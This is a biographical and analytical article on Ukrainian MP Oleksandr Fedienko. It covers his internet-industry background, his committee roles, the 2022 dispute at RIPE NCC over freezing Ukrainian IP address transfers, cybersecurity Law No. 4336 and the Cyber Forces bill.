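# Oleksandr Fedienko: a Ukrainian MP's career and his positions on cybersecurity, drones and AI

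## From the internet industry to parliament

Oleksandr Fedienko is a Ukrainian politician and former internet executive. He entered the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, in 2019 with President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's party, Servant of the People, and has sat there since. He heads the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Committee on National Security, Defence and Intelligence (the security committee). He still held that post on 30 September 2026, according to InternetUA's *«Неможливо поставити ППО на кожен дата-центр»* (2026), a news report on protecting data centres from attack. Most of his public work concerns telecommunications and cyber defence, and since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 it has also covered drones and artificial intelligence. English-language sources also spell his surname in other ways, including Fediienko, Fediyenko and Fedyenko.

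Reliable information about his education is scarce. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and holders of public office, lists seven universities and academies for him, which is a lot for one person. The list comes entirely from Wikidata, which anyone can edit, and doesn't show when he attended, what he studied or whether he finished.

Kyiv Post's *Here are the 225 lawmakers going to Ukraine’s parliament*, a guide to the winners of the 2019 election, described Fedienko as 47 years old and the head of both an internet provider called IMK and the Ukrainian Internet Association. His public career began at the association, which is better known as the Internet Association of Ukraine (InAU).

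### The Internet Association of Ukraine

Companies and organisations founded InAU, the trade body of Ukraine's internet industry, in Kyiv in November 2000. Its members include internet providers, content companies, media outlets, equipment suppliers and public organisations, according to Kopiyka, a provider that joined in April 2019. The association gives its members legal advice, represents them before government bodies and works with parliamentary committees on draft laws. Kopiyka was writing as a proud new member, so its remarks about InAU's "significant influence" need some discounting. InAU also owns UA-IX, the country's largest internet exchange, according to WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Ukrainian Internet Association*. An internet exchange is where separate networks hand traffic to each other directly, without paying a third company to carry it.

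The head of InAU spoke for businesses that had to carry out, and often pay for, the state's decisions about the internet. The association had a history of resisting such decisions. In October 2003 and again in June 2006, it warned that government plans to regulate the internet amounted to censorship. Those warnings almost certainly came before Fedienko's time, so they are weak evidence of his own opinions.

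It is uncertain how long Fedienko led InAU. In November 2022, a correspondent who signed as Alexandr (2022) attacked him on a mailing list of RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam-based registry that records who holds internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. The writer accused him of having done nothing, in five years as head of InAU, for internet companies in the territories that Russia had occupied since 2014. If five years is right, he took over in about 2014, but the message is weak evidence because it is hostile and signed with only a first name.

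The evidence for September 2018 is firmer. The programme of IGF-UA's *IX Ukrainian Internet Governance Forum* (2018), a one-day conference in Kyiv, lists Fedienko as head of the InAU board and moderator of the opening plenary, "Freedom and security in Internet". His panel included the chair of parliament's committee on informatisation and communications, an officer of the cyber police, a digital rights campaigner and the head of InAU's own committee on human rights and freedom of speech. He then appeared as an expert in the cybersecurity session, where one speaker asked whether cybersecurity legislation was a boon or would destroy the market for internet access. Another spoke about a proposed memorandum between internet providers and the state's cybersecurity bodies on fighting cybercrime.

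Fedienko later faced these questions as a legislator: how much the state may demand of private networks in the name of security, and who checks the state. The 2018 programme gives no title for a talk by him, and his job as a moderator was to put questions, so it does not show whether he shared the industry's dislike of regulation or favoured security measures. The forum does show that he knew the main institutions in the field before he had any power over them. RIPE NCC was one of its co-organisers, alongside InAU.

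### The 2019 election

Ukraine's July 2019 parliamentary election filled 225 seats from party lists, in proportion to each party's national vote, and the rest from single-seat districts. Fedienko entered parliament on the Servant of the People list, so he does not represent a district.

He was No. 92 on that list. Kyiv Post gave his number as 89 because it counted only the winners, and the party had struck four people off the list before election day, according to LB.ua's *Newly-elected MP on propresidential party list gives up seat* (2019). The official numbers are therefore slightly higher. For example, Oleksii Ustenko is 83rd in Kyiv Post's count but No. 86 in Ukrainian News Agency's *CEC Registers First 25 MPs*, which relayed the electoral commission's own registration. Adding the same three places to Fedienko's 89 gives 92.

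The party had existed as a political force for only a few months, and it filled its list with people from outside politics. Kyiv Post's guide includes an Olympic wrestler, the founder of a jewellery brand and a comedian who worked at a wedding agency, as well as several people from the digital business. Mykhailo Fedorov, Zelenskyy's digital adviser, had founded a social-media marketing company, and Mykhailo Kriachko was its chief operating officer. Yehor Chernev had run an advertising sales house and worked for a union of digital companies. Olena Khomenko managed digital products at Zelenskyy's entertainment company. Fedienko's experience differed from theirs because he had run an internet provider.

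### How parliament passes a bill

By LB.ua's count, Servant of the People won 124 seats from its list and 130 in the districts, for a total of 254. That was more than the 226 votes needed to pass a law in the Verkhovna Rada. The threshold is a majority of the 450 seats that the constitution provides for, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Voters filled only 424 of those seats in 2019, because Ukraine could not hold elections in Crimea or in the occupied parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. By July 2026, departures had reduced the number of sitting deputies to 390, but a law still needs 226 votes, or about 58 per cent of them.

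The president, the government and any individual deputy can submit a bill. A deputy's submission follows a fixed form. For example, one on the use of the electromagnetic spectrum, which Fedienko was listed to present to the Verkhovna Rada, included a three-page draft law, a four-page explanatory note and a ten-page table comparing the existing law with the proposed wording. Most Ukrainian bills amend older laws, so the table is usually the quickest way to see what would change.

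The bill then goes to a lead committee, which examines it, manages the text and advises the chamber. Other committees may also give opinions. At first reading, the chamber votes on whether to accept the bill as a basis for further work. Deputies can then file amendments. The lead committee recommends which to accept and brings a revised text back for second reading, where parliament normally passes or rejects the law as a whole. A third reading is possible but less common. The president can sign the law or send it back, and parliament needs 300 votes to override a veto.

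Much of a bill's substance can change between the two readings. When the digital committee met on 8 May 2024 to prepare a bill on mobile roaming for second reading, it had 63 proposed amendments to consider, according to the transcript, the Verkhovna Rada's *Стенограма засідання Комітету з питань цифрової трансформації* (2024). Bills can also wait a long time at this stage. In February 2024 Fedienko told the Verkhovna Rada's press service that he hoped parliament would "soon" take up the second reading of draft law No. 8087, on protecting state information systems, though a deputy in his position could not call the vote himself.

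News reports introduce Fedienko as head of a parliamentary subcommittee, a small group of committee members who prepare questions in one field for the full committee. The head influences what reaches colleagues and in what form, and journalists tend to call that person first when something goes wrong. But the head has one vote in committee and one in the chamber, like everyone else, and does not speak for the government.

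### Deputy chair of the digital committee

At the end of August 2019, the new parliament endorsed 23 committees, almost all chaired by MPs from Servant of the People, according to Interfax's *Twenty-three Verkhovna Rada committees formed*. One was the Committee on Digital Transformation, which took over the field of the old committee on informatisation and communications. The old committee's chair had sat on Fedienko's panel in Kyiv eleven months earlier. Fedienko, who had led the industry's side in talks with parliament, became one of the new committee's deputy chairs.

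One example of his work there is the committee's oversight review of how Law No. 2163-VIII, "On the Basic Principles of Cybersecurity of Ukraine", worked in practice. The law, which parliament passed in October 2017, established the basic division of cyber defence tasks among the security service, the police, the military and other agencies.

The Verkhovna Rada's report of the session quotes Fedienko, as deputy chair, calling the law an "important stage" in building a national cybersecurity system. He added that "many issues need to be refined and improved". Representatives attended from the National Security and Defence Council, the State Special Communications Service (which protects government communications), the Ministry of Defence, the armed forces, the police, the Security Service of Ukraine and the Foreign Intelligence Service.

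The committee recommended that the government and the agencies speed up work on draft laws to define the state's critical infrastructure, meaning the public and private facilities that the state considers essential and requires to meet protection rules. Without a definition, nobody could be sure which power companies or internet providers had to follow which rules. Parliament passed a law on critical infrastructure in November 2021, so the review session very probably took place before then.

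The committee also recommended settling the legal mechanism for an independent audit of the main actors in the national cybersecurity system. This recommendation was more awkward because several of those actors were present, and an outsider would have judged how well the security service and the communications agency did their jobs. The committee asked for more research capacity and better public knowledge of cyber risks. It expected its proposals to lead to inspections of state institutions, checks on whether each had a full information security system, and quick action against leaks.

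It is hard to tell how much of this was Fedienko's own doing, because his quoted remarks are mild and the recommendations were the committee's. They were also only recommendations, and the government still had to draft the laws. They were based on the complaint that Ukraine had created cybersecurity duties without making clear who had to carry them out or who checked. Fedienko had reason to know this problem from the providers' side.

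### The move to the security committee

Fedienko left the digital committee on 6 October 2022, when parliament transferred him and four other deputies to the security committee. The other four included Khomenko and Chernev, who became a deputy chair, so three of the five newcomers had come into politics from the digital business. Oleksandr Zavitnevych remained chair. The changes are listed in *The Verkhovna Rada updated the composition of the national security, defence, and intelligence committee* by NAKO, a Ukrainian group that monitors corruption in the defence sector.

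The whole chamber votes on committee assignments, which need the same majority as a law. This resolution, No. 8101, got 228 votes, two more than the minimum. The party had won 254 seats three years earlier but could no longer be sure of passing even a routine personnel decision.

NAKO gives the day and month of the vote, and a letter from the same month shows that the year was 2022. In *Committee of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine on Digital Transformation Request*, dated 20 October, RIPE NCC's managing director, Hans Petter Holen (2022), answered a letter that Fedienko had sent on 11 October about protecting Ukrainian internet addresses. Holen addressed him as a member of the security committee, although the subject line still attributed the request to the digital committee, which is understandable so soon after the vote.

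It is less clear when he took over the cybersecurity subcommittee. He headed it by December 2023, when a cyberattack cut off Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. UNN's *The Verkhovna Rada Committee on National Security plans to hold a meeting* quotes him as the subcommittee's head while the committee was preparing to question the company. That leaves a period of about fourteen months in which he could have taken over.

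Profiles that still call Fedienko deputy chair of the digital committee have therefore been out of date since October 2022. An author page at the Ukrainian news site LIGA, *Oleksandr Fediienco*, lists his current posts on the security committee and its cybersecurity subcommittee. The mistake is easy to make because he never stopped working on telecommunications law. In May 2025 he and other deputies submitted bill No. 13264, which would change article 43 of the law on electronic communications. His old committee was the lead committee for the bill. Its agenda for 7 October 2025, the Verkhovna Rada's *Порядок денний засідання Комітету з питань цифрової трансформації* (2025), allotted the bill ten minutes and listed Fedienko as presenting it as a visiting deputy, with Serhii Shtepa, a deputy chair of the committee, as co-rapporteur.

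## Who controls Ukraine's internet addresses and its telecom regulator

Five days after joining the security committee, Fedienko wrote to RIPE NCC about protecting Ukrainian internet addresses. The letter started a public quarrel with people from his old industry over how far to restrict providers' right to sell their addresses in wartime.

### How a provider can lose its addresses

An IP address is a number that networks use to deliver data to the right place. Providers hold these numbers in blocks and assign them to customers. The older format, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and almost all of them are taken, so a provider that needs more usually has to buy them from another company. *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses*, an article by Ukraine's national news agency, Ukrinform, gives a price of 35 to 50 euros per address. At that rate, a block of 1,024 is worth about 36,000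 to 51,000 euros.

A buyer becomes the recognised holder when RIPE NCC changes its register. Staff first check the companies' registration and the authority of the people who sign, and they may ask for identity documents. But they can't tell whether somebody threatened the person who signed, as RIPE NCC conceded in an article that Holen attached to his reply to Fedienko. A director in an occupied city could therefore transfer a block of addresses to a Russian company using papers that looked valid. Where two recognised states claim the same area, RIPE NCC may accept company documents from either one, so a director could use Russian papers.

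It is much harder to establish how often this has happened. Fedienko told Ukrinform that he knew of operators in Kherson who gave up their addresses under torture. In Media Center Ukraine's *Active work to protect and preserve Ukrainian segment of the Internet continues* (2023), Olena Kushnir, who runs a Ukrainian provider and advised a deputy minister of digital transformation, described beatings of network owners and technicians. Neither named a company or a block of addresses. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, found dozens of registrations of Ukrainian addresses in which the recorded location had changed to Russia, but this doesn't show who made the changes or under what pressure.

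Network operators had this fear before Fedienko voiced it. Alex Semenyaka of RIPE NCC wrote that in March and April 2022, operators in the war zone had sent many inquiries about protecting their resources.

### The letters of October 2022

RIPE NCC keeps the register, but RIPE, a community open to anyone, writes the rules. RIPE decides by "rough consensus", meaning that participants must address every objection but need not satisfy everyone who objects. RIPE NCC had already refused one request from the Ukrainian government. In a letter of 10 March 2022, *Official Request from Ukrainian Government to Help Stop Russian War*, it told a deputy prime minister that it could not withdraw the addresses of its Russian members.

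Fedienko seems to have understood that RIPE NCC must act within RIPE policy. Holen noted in his reply of 20 October that Fedienko had acknowledged this in his letter, and invited him to raise the matter at the community's meeting in Belgrade six days later.

The attached article set out four possible measures. RIPE NCC preferred the mildest. Any transfer from a "distressed" area would carry a warning that the registry would reverse it if a court later annulled the documents, and the warning would follow the addresses to any later buyer. Rejecting all requests from such areas would give complete protection but would also block honest sales and expose RIPE NCC to claims for damages. A "freeze button" would let a holder lock its own addresses for, say, six months, although a malicious employee might use it to sabotage a sale.

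The last option was to have national governments verify requests. RIPE NCC thought this would probably work but disliked it because it would have to offer the same power to governments elsewhere in its region. Many of the countries in distress have governments that want more control over the internet.

According to RIPE's minutes of the Belgrade meeting, Andrii Pylypenko, representing Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, suggested freezing suspicious requests in direct cooperation with Ukrainian government bodies. The Internet Association of Ukraine (2022) sent its own letter on 26 October, the day of the discussion. It asked for stricter document checks during martial law and for six months afterwards, and suggested using a commercial database of Ukrainian companies, which cost 1,854 euros a year. It wanted transfers out of Ukraine blocked until those checks were in place. It also asked RIPE NCC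 to keep Russian participants out of the policy discussion.

### The case for a nationwide freeze

On 1 November, in *Regarding information manipulation, regarding the situation with the transfer of IP addresses* (2022), a post to a RIPE mailing list, Fedienko asked for a halt to all transfers throughout Ukraine until the registry had a secure procedure. That would have stopped a sale between two companies in Kyiv. In a "generalized response" to his critics (2022) that evening, he said he was supporting the proposals of two industry associations, and that nine of the Internet Association's twelve board members had backed its letter. The second group, APPK, did propose freezing all transfers from Ukraine, but the Internet Association, his old group, had asked for something narrower.

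He argued for a nationwide freeze mainly on the grounds that Russian missiles were falling everywhere and an attack from Belarus might follow. This is a weak argument, because a missile strike on Lviv doesn't force anyone there to sign a transfer. Olha Sira, who opposed the freeze, made the same point in *Measures to Protect Ukrainian Networks* (2022), a later exchange on the list. Kushnir gave her a better reason for a nationwide rule, saying that Ukraine had closed its public company registers during the war, so outsiders could no longer check who was entitled to sign for any Ukrainian company. Sira answered that this problem already had a solution.

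Fedienko also worried about state websites and databases that ran on addresses held by companies outside Ukrainian jurisdiction. His most persistent opponent, Max Tulyev, proposed that the state join the registry and buy its own addresses. Tulyev ran an IPv4 business and sat on the board of the Internet Association, where he had voted against the association's letter.

Tulyev objected mainly on grounds of ownership. In *IP adress transferring in Ukraine* (2022), he told a supporter of the restrictions that addresses were not a national resource and that a barrier to moving them abroad amounted to communism. Fedienko replied that providers didn't own the addresses either and acquired only a right to use them. That reasonably answers the claim of private ownership, but it doesn't establish that Ukraine has a claim to them. In *Dear Olga Syra and Paul BD, thank you for your correspondence* (2022),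 Paul BD argued that addresses are public and that some legitimate holders in Russian-controlled territory would move their registrations to Russian companies even if Kyiv objected.

Several people expected new opportunities for bribery. Tulyev had warned in October, in the thread *Protecting Resource Holders in Distressed Areas* (2022), that government review would mean paying "a huge bribe" for a letter of authorisation. Alexandra Askochenskaya (2022), in *UA IP transfers situation*, called control of transfers by one state body "a direct path to corruption". Fedienko replied that he fully agreed with her. He wanted RIPE NCC to write the rules itself and freeze transfers in the meantime, which would have left no official able to sell approvals.

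Fedienko's critics did not believe he would stop at a temporary freeze. Replying to his first post, Tulyev accused him of drafting a law that would have made mobile operators cut off any phone missing from a state database. He also said Fedienko's first draft of the law on electronic communications would have forced providers to install government-controlled equipment for censorship and surveillance. Tulyev was an angry opponent and quoted neither draft, so his accusations are weak evidence of what Fedienko had proposed, but they explain why he saw the freeze as a first step towards permanent control.

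Fedienko accused Tulyev of protecting his own business. A participant in another exchange on the list pointed out that Tulyev had just announced a service for moving addresses out of Ukraine. Tulyev replied to Fedienko that a closed market would suit him, because it would raise the world price and might let him buy cheaply inside Ukraine. Both accounts of his interest could be true, but they are weak evidence about whether a freeze was a good idea.

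According to the list's archive, the Alexandr who had accused Fedienko of neglecting occupied networks as head of the Internet Association was Alexander Buzaev. Fedienko confirmed the five years but didn't answer the charge directly. He wrote that Buzaev and five other critics were lying and worked for Tulyev. Tulyev had already insisted that the people writing in were real address holders. A better defence would have been the association's record in 2018, when Fedienko was its head. Pylypenko later told Ukrinform that it had warned RIPE NCC that year against dealing with the Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk.

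Fedienko's argument was weakest in its evidence for the threat. He had written that companies were already re-registering addresses from occupied territory. Tulyev agreed that such transfers took place but said there was no evidence that any had been forced. Paul BD asked for a concrete example. In his reply of 2 November, Fedienko repeated that the transfers were risky, especially in occupied areas, but gave no example.

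### The voluntary lock

Holen announced the same day that, as an interim measure, every transfer request from a Ukrainian network would go to him personally. He reported general support in Belgrade for a temporary freeze but noted the opposition on the mailing list. He also said that Ukrainian operators did not want their government to approve changes to the register. The measure may have worked much like a freeze. Sira complained on 5 December that no Ukrainian holder had completed a transfer since the Belgrade meeting, and called this a "hidden ban".

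According to *Minutes 163rd Executive Board Meeting* (Coutinho, 2022), RIPE NCC's board considered four sets of temporary restrictions on 14 and 15 December and voted unanimously to let any holder lock its own addresses against transfer until 1 July 2023. It also required notarised documents for every transfer from Ukraine, including requests already waiting. A week later, RIPE NCC replied to the Internet Association (2022) that it had no authority to exclude Russians from the community's discussions.

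If a provider has locked its block of addresses, RIPE NCC won't process a transfer during that period, even if someone forces the provider to sign the papers. The provider has to apply for the lock in time, though. Kushnir pointed out in June 2023 that applicants needed notarised documents, and that notaries were a problem in the occupied territories. As a result, the people in most danger were among those least able to use the lock.

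In October 2023, the community reached consensus on proposal 2023-03, which turned the temporary measure into policy. RIPE NCC had put the permanent lock into effect by 3 January 2024, as Dall'Ara (2024) announced in *2023-03 Policy Proposal "Voluntary Transfer Lock" Implemented*. Fedienko had helped to get the problem onto the agenda, and RIPE NCC tightened its checks for the whole country, but he didn't get the compulsory freeze he wanted. The lock is voluntary, and is essentially the "freeze button" that Tulyev had called the best option in October 2022.

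### The complaint about seized addresses

By late 2025 Fedienko was concentrating on addresses that providers had already lost, which a lock can't recover. The Ukrinform article is undated, but it mentions the European Union's 19th package of sanctions against Russia, adopted in October 2025. In it Fedienko says people will blame Ukraine for a cyberattack from a seized address, just as they would for a bombing by a Russian in a car with Ukrainian number plates. He also wants to stop Russians from selling the addresses and spending the proceeds on the war.

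According to the Ukrinform article, RIPE NCC is breaking EU sanctions by serving telecom enterprises in occupied Donetsk and Luhansk. The Dutch foreign ministry had clarified by 2021 that IP addresses count as "economic resources", which the registry must freeze if the holder is under sanctions, and the EU has since listed several of the enterprises by name. The article doesn't mention that the EU's sixth sanctions package, in 2022, exempted resources "strictly necessary for the provision of electronic communication services". The Dutch authorities confirmed that this covers internet addresses, according to RIPE NCC's *Dutch Authorities Confirm Internet Number Resources Fall Within Sanctions Exemption*. The exemption refers to services by EU operators, so it's unclear how far it protects a state enterprise in Donetsk, but it makes the violation much less clear-cut than the article suggests.

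In practice, RIPE NCC has frozen very little that could belong to these enterprises. Its quarterly sanctions report of July 2026 lists four restricted holders registered in Russia, with 1,024 IPv4 addresses between them, and none registered in Ukraine. Only one of the four is formally frozen. The other three are "on hold" because RIPE NCC could not complete its checks. The report doesn't name the holders, so the Donetsk and Luhansk enterprises may or may not be among them.

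Even a complete freeze would address only Fedienko's worry about money. RIPE NCC freezes only the registration of addresses, so a sanctioned company can't sell its block of addresses but can still send traffic from it.

He has also come to favour stricter supervision of the registry. In 2022 he wanted RIPE NCC to write its own rules. He now says that Russians have "taken over control" of the organisation and that European regulators and state institutions should oversee it. Ukrinform offers no evidence of a Russian takeover beyond his word. Askochenskaya's objection to control by a single national body doesn't quite apply to his proposal, but Tulyev's objection to government intrusion does.

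### The contest for the telecom regulator

In September 2026 Fedienko complained that officials had kept him from watching them. The dispute concerned NKEK, Ukraine's national regulator of electronic communications, radio spectrum and postal services. It sets rules for mobile operators and internet providers, so its members matter a great deal to the industry he came from. Under the law on NKEK, the regulator has seven members, including the chair, and can exercise its powers once more than half are in post.

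A commission selects candidates for those seats. Fedienko asked the government to tell him in advance when the commission would meet, so that he could attend as a member of parliament. According to a 9 September InternetUA report, he was first told that the Cabinet of Ministers' secretariat had received no information about any meeting. After he pressed the matter, he received about two and a half hours' notice that the commission would hold its first meeting on 4 September at 14:30.

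InternetUA firmly sides with Fedienko. Its headline says that NKEK is "afraid" of his presence, but nothing in the article shows that the regulator had any part in the late notice, which concerned a commission and a secretariat on the government's side. The article includes no comment from the Cabinet or NKEK. It acknowledges that the timing may have been accidental, then suggests a pattern without describing an earlier case. It cites the constitution and the law in general terms, without naming a provision on how much notice a deputy must get.

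If InternetUA has the sequence of events right, a modest complaint is still justified. Two and a half hours is too little time to study the candidates, and an official who knew nothing of a meeting shortly before it took place was either badly informed or unhelpful. These events don't show that anyone rigged the selection. Fedienko, who calls himself an "inconvenient deputy", said he would keep reminding officials of their obligations.

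## Cyber defence laws and the Cyber Forces bill

Fedienko helped initiate two of Ukraine's main cyber defence bills. The first, on protecting state information systems, became law in 2025. The second would create a Cyber Forces branch within the armed forces, but parliament had not held the final vote on it as of November 2026.

### The attacks on Kyivstar and the state registers

Fedienko at first responded cautiously to the December 2023 attack on Kyivstar. "It is necessary to draw some conclusions," he told UNN the next day, but he proposed no new rules for private operators.

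He was far more confident about the state's systems. In *Oleksandr Fediienko*, a February 2024 press release from the Verkhovna Rada, he placed Ukraine among the ten countries that best protect their state registers. He considered critical infrastructure and state information "sufficiently protected" and said that Ukrainian specialists were repelling all attacks on state systems, which did not include Kyivstar's. He cited international rankings but did not name them.

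Ten months later, Russian hackers attacked the state registers and temporarily disabled key Ministry of Justice systems. "Sufficiently protected" was clearly wrong, though one successful attack doesn't prove that Ukraine protected its registers worse than other countries, most of which never face an opponent like Russia. dev.ua's *The President signed a bill that will form the principles* quotes an expert, Korsun, who blamed a lack of qualified staff and a habit of funding the system with whatever money was left over. Those problems very probably existed in February 2024 too.

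### What Law No. 4336 requires

Fedienko wanted more legislation even as he praised the state's defences. He said draft law No. 8087 would put a cybersecurity specialist in every government agency, set up a platform for sharing incident information and introduce checks on suppliers. Draft law No. 11290, which went to parliament in May 2024 and later became Law No. 4336, contained versions of all three measures. It also amended the 2017 cybersecurity law that he had reviewed on the digital committee.

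The new law mainly changes how a state body shows that its systems are safe. Under the old rules, the body had to build a "comprehensive" protection system and get the State Special Communications Service to certify it. According to *Ukraine Enacts New Cybersecurity Law* (Kotliarov and Tsyba, 2025), many people considered this outdated. Now the body assesses the risks to its own system and draws up a list of protective measures, starting from the service's minimum or a standard for its sector. It then declares that the system complies, and must keep the measures in place for as long as the system runs. If the system holds no state secrets, the body can instead get a certificate from an accredited outside assessor.

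A public body that owns critical information systems must also report significant incidents, keep secure backups of state data and check that no component is in Russia or occupied territory. Its suppliers must take precautions proportionate to the risk they pose. According to an official summary, *Закон України № 4336-IX Ключові зміни*, state bodies and critical infrastructure facilities must also create posts for cybersecurity managers and specialists. CERT-UA, the government's emergency response team, responds to attacks together with sectoral and regional teams.

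This approach is more flexible than the old certificate, but it relies heavily on the people who run each system. A ministry that declares its own register secure may be careless or mistaken. The approach also depends on secondary rules, and Kotliarov and Tsyba expected the government to adopt more than 30.

### The failed vote and the outsourcing remark

The bill failed in parliament on 12 March 2025. Fedienko reacted angrily at a cybersecurity forum in Kyiv, according to dev.ua's *Lawmaker Fedienko proposes outsourcing the issue of cyber defense from the state*, which gives no vote count. He said that deputies had rejected the bill for political rather than technical reasons, and that they understood land and water but after five years digital security was still "a dark forest for them". Fedienko had served alongside them for all five years and headed the cybersecurity subcommittee, so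 explaining the subject to them was partly his job.

He also called the state a "bad manager" of cybersecurity and said it should outsource a significant part of the work. He thought private companies were already more systematic about it. This is a natural view for a former internet executive, but he didn't specify which functions he meant. Paying a company to watch a ministry's network for intruders is a much smaller step than letting it decide who may see secret data. His own bill only partly followed this approach. It brought in private-sector experts and outside assessors, but it also gave the State Special Communications Service more powers and made agencies employ their own specialists.

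Parliament passed the bill on 27 March with 240 votes, according to Fedienko in Ukrinform's *Ukraine to establish national cyberattack response system*. He called it a "historic event". It is unclear what had changed in the previous two weeks. Parliament in Times of War's *Legislative activity of the VRU in the security sector in March 2025* (2025) notes that hackers attacked the state railway in late March, but there is no evidence that this changed any votes.

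After the president signed the law, Fedienko said that it had survived "haters", former deputy defence ministers and opinion leaders who had worked "in unison with the Russians" to bring it down. He named nobody and gave no evidence in the remark, which dev.ua published. People had an ordinary reason to doubt the bill. *The state is reforming cyber defense after a large-scale hack* (Yarmolenko and Gusiev, 2025) reports that the agency that would gain powers was already facing renewed criticism. Fedienko had answered his critics in much the same way in 2022, when he said that opponents of the address freeze were working for Tulyev.

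### Personal liability for poor protection

By 2026 Fedienko thought that the new rules would not work unless people were held responsible for ignoring them. dev.ua's *I don't remember ministers being held responsible* (2026) reports his argument at the Kyiv forum on cyber resilience that the state tells critical infrastructure enterprises how to protect themselves, but many private ones resist because protection costs money and requires new staff. The heads of state enterprises then use that resistance as an excuse to do nothing themselves. He wants the heads of critical infrastructure bodies, above all state ones, to be personally liable for poor protection against both missiles and hackers, and to face criminal charges if necessary.

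He compared these managers with bankers, who invest in security because they know a breach could lose them money and damage their reputation. The comparison works for incentives, because a bank suffers directly when hackers steal its money, while citizens bear much of the harm when a ministry loses a register. A personal penalty would give the minister a reason to care. But bankers also have to meet cybersecurity requirements set by the National Bank of Ukraine, so they aren't acting only out of self-interest.

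His main example was the loss of state registers, for which he said no official or minister had suffered any real punishment. That slightly overstates the case. Yarmolenko and Gusiev reported that after the December 2024 attack, the ministry audited the state company that ran the registers and fired its director. In their account, though, no minister lost a job over it, and dismissal is a much lighter penalty than a criminal conviction.

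Some managers may protect their systems badly because they lack people and money. The National Security and Defense Council's review of cybersecurity in 2025 described a constant shortage of both. Threatening a director with prison won't help an agency hire specialists it can't afford. It might also discourage the director from reporting an attack, which Law No. 4336 requires. A workable rule would have to distinguish a manager who ignored a known weakness from one who asked for money to fix it and was refused.

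When Fedienko spoke, his committee and parliament's law enforcement committee had not settled these questions. They were still discussing whether the penalties should be administrative (usually a fine in Ukraine) or criminal. He hoped for a compromise soon. His new position is hard to reconcile with his assurance in February 2024 that the registers were well protected. The attack was a good reason to change his mind, but dev.ua did not report him acknowledging the change.

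### What the Cyber Forces would do

Draft law No. 12349, which deputies registered in December 2024, covers attack as well as defence. It would make the Cyber Forces a separate branch of the armed forces, to plan and carry out military cyber operations and protect the military's own networks. They could gather intelligence in cyberspace to prepare those operations, and also operate in the electromagnetic spectrum. SUD.UA's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine Prepare to Create Cyber Forces* (2026) describes the text for second reading, which also provides for military schools, research laboratories and test sites for studying malicious software.

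The bill would create a reserve of people with technical skills, including foreigners and people who aren't subject to mobilisation. Reservists could work remotely from anywhere if their commanders agreed. Full-time personnel in cyber defence roles would earn 1.8 times the basic salary for an equivalent post elsewhere in the armed forces. The president could award up to 1.33 million hryvnias (roughly 30,000 dollars) for a strategic operation aimed at preventing armed aggression against Ukraine. Awards from the commander-in-chief and the head of the Cyber Forces would be smaller.

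In Ukrinform's *MP: More comments and suggestions may be added*, Fedienko credited a working group at the security committee with helping to write the Cyber Forces bill. The group included the Ministry of Defence, the General Staff, the security service, military intelligence and the State Special Communications Service. He said that the current and previous presidents' cybersecurity strategies had both called for cyber forces, but that the earlier government had never submitted a bill.

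### The case for deterrence

His main argument for the bill is that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and so needs other ways to deter an enemy. He added that cyber warfare is constant, whereas conventional wars eventually end. He told Ukrinform that NATO had recognised cyberspace as a domain of warfare in 2016 and equated cyberattacks with the use of nuclear weapons as an element of deterrence. He compared cyberattacks with nuclear weapons again on 9 October 2025, the day of the first reading, according to Espreso's *Ukrainian parliament passes law establishing Cyber Forces* (2025).

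He is right that NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations, alongside air, land and sea, which it did in the communiqué from its Warsaw summit in July 2016. But he is wrong about the nuclear weapons, because the communiqué compared the harm that cyberattacks could do to that of a conventional attack.

The deterrence argument is weak even without the mistake about NATO. A nuclear power can tell its enemies roughly what it would do to them, but a cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that the enemy hasn't found, so announcing the weapon gives the enemy a chance to fix the flaw. Ukraine's military hackers have also been attacking Russian systems since February 2022, according to Viktor Taran, a serving soldier, in his opinion piece *Кібервійська України воюють без закону* (2026), which puts the direct damage to Russia in 2025 at 220 million dollars. Such attacks may well be useful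 in a war, but they haven't persuaded Russia to stop it.

Fedienko's argument about coordination is better. He said that Ukrainian institutions sometimes "compete" with one another in cyberspace instead of fighting the enemy, and that a single command would synchronise their operations (BlackSeaNews, *Україна отримала доступ до Резерву кібербезпеки ЄС*, 2026). This competition also helps explain why agreement was difficult, since a single command might limit what each institution could do by itself.

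### A thousand amendments

The bill passed its first reading with 255 votes in favour. But on 16 January 2026 the General Staff and military intelligence still had objections, even though both had belonged to the working group. The National Security and Defense Council's *Coordination meeting to align positions on Draft Law of Ukraine No. 12349* (2026) records a decision to send their remarks to the committee but does not describe them. On 26 February the General Staff announced that the committee and the military had finished the text, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Draft law on CyberForces prepared for second reading* (2026).

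The bill also came off parliament's agenda in February. Mykhailo Makaruk, spokesman for the volunteer intelligence group InformNapalm, blamed Andrii Motovylovets, a deputy from Fedienko's own party. Makaruk asked the security service to check whether the removal amounted to wartime sabotage. The dev.ua article *The spokesperson for the InformNapalm intelligence community accused the MP of blocking* includes no reply from Motovylovets.

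In March Fedienko instead blamed one deputy, saying that she had submitted 1,000 "spam" amendments and was using them for blackmail, although every faction supported the bill. dev.ua's *Bezugla blocked the vote on the bill on cyber forces* identified her as Mariana Bezuhla, who had also entered parliament with Servant of the People. Deputies can use amendments to take up a lot of time, and the roaming bill had only 63 proposed amendments in 2024. But Fedienko didn't say what Bezuhla was demanding, so his charge of blackmail is hard to assess. Some hackers who support Ukraine's war effort took his side, including Mykyta Knysh, who seemed surprised to agree with him.

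Fedienko made the argument in parliament on 30 April, during the half-hour for deputies' speeches, after a party colleague gave up his turn. According to the Verkhovna Rada's *Стенограма пленарного засідання 30 квітня 2026 року* (2026), he said that the Cyber Forces were already working around the clock but lacked a law to give them full status, clear rules and protection. He also said Russia was responding to their operations by appealing to the International Criminal Court. A Ukrainian law couldn't prevent that court from hearing a case, though clear rules and a formal chain of command might help a soldier's defence.

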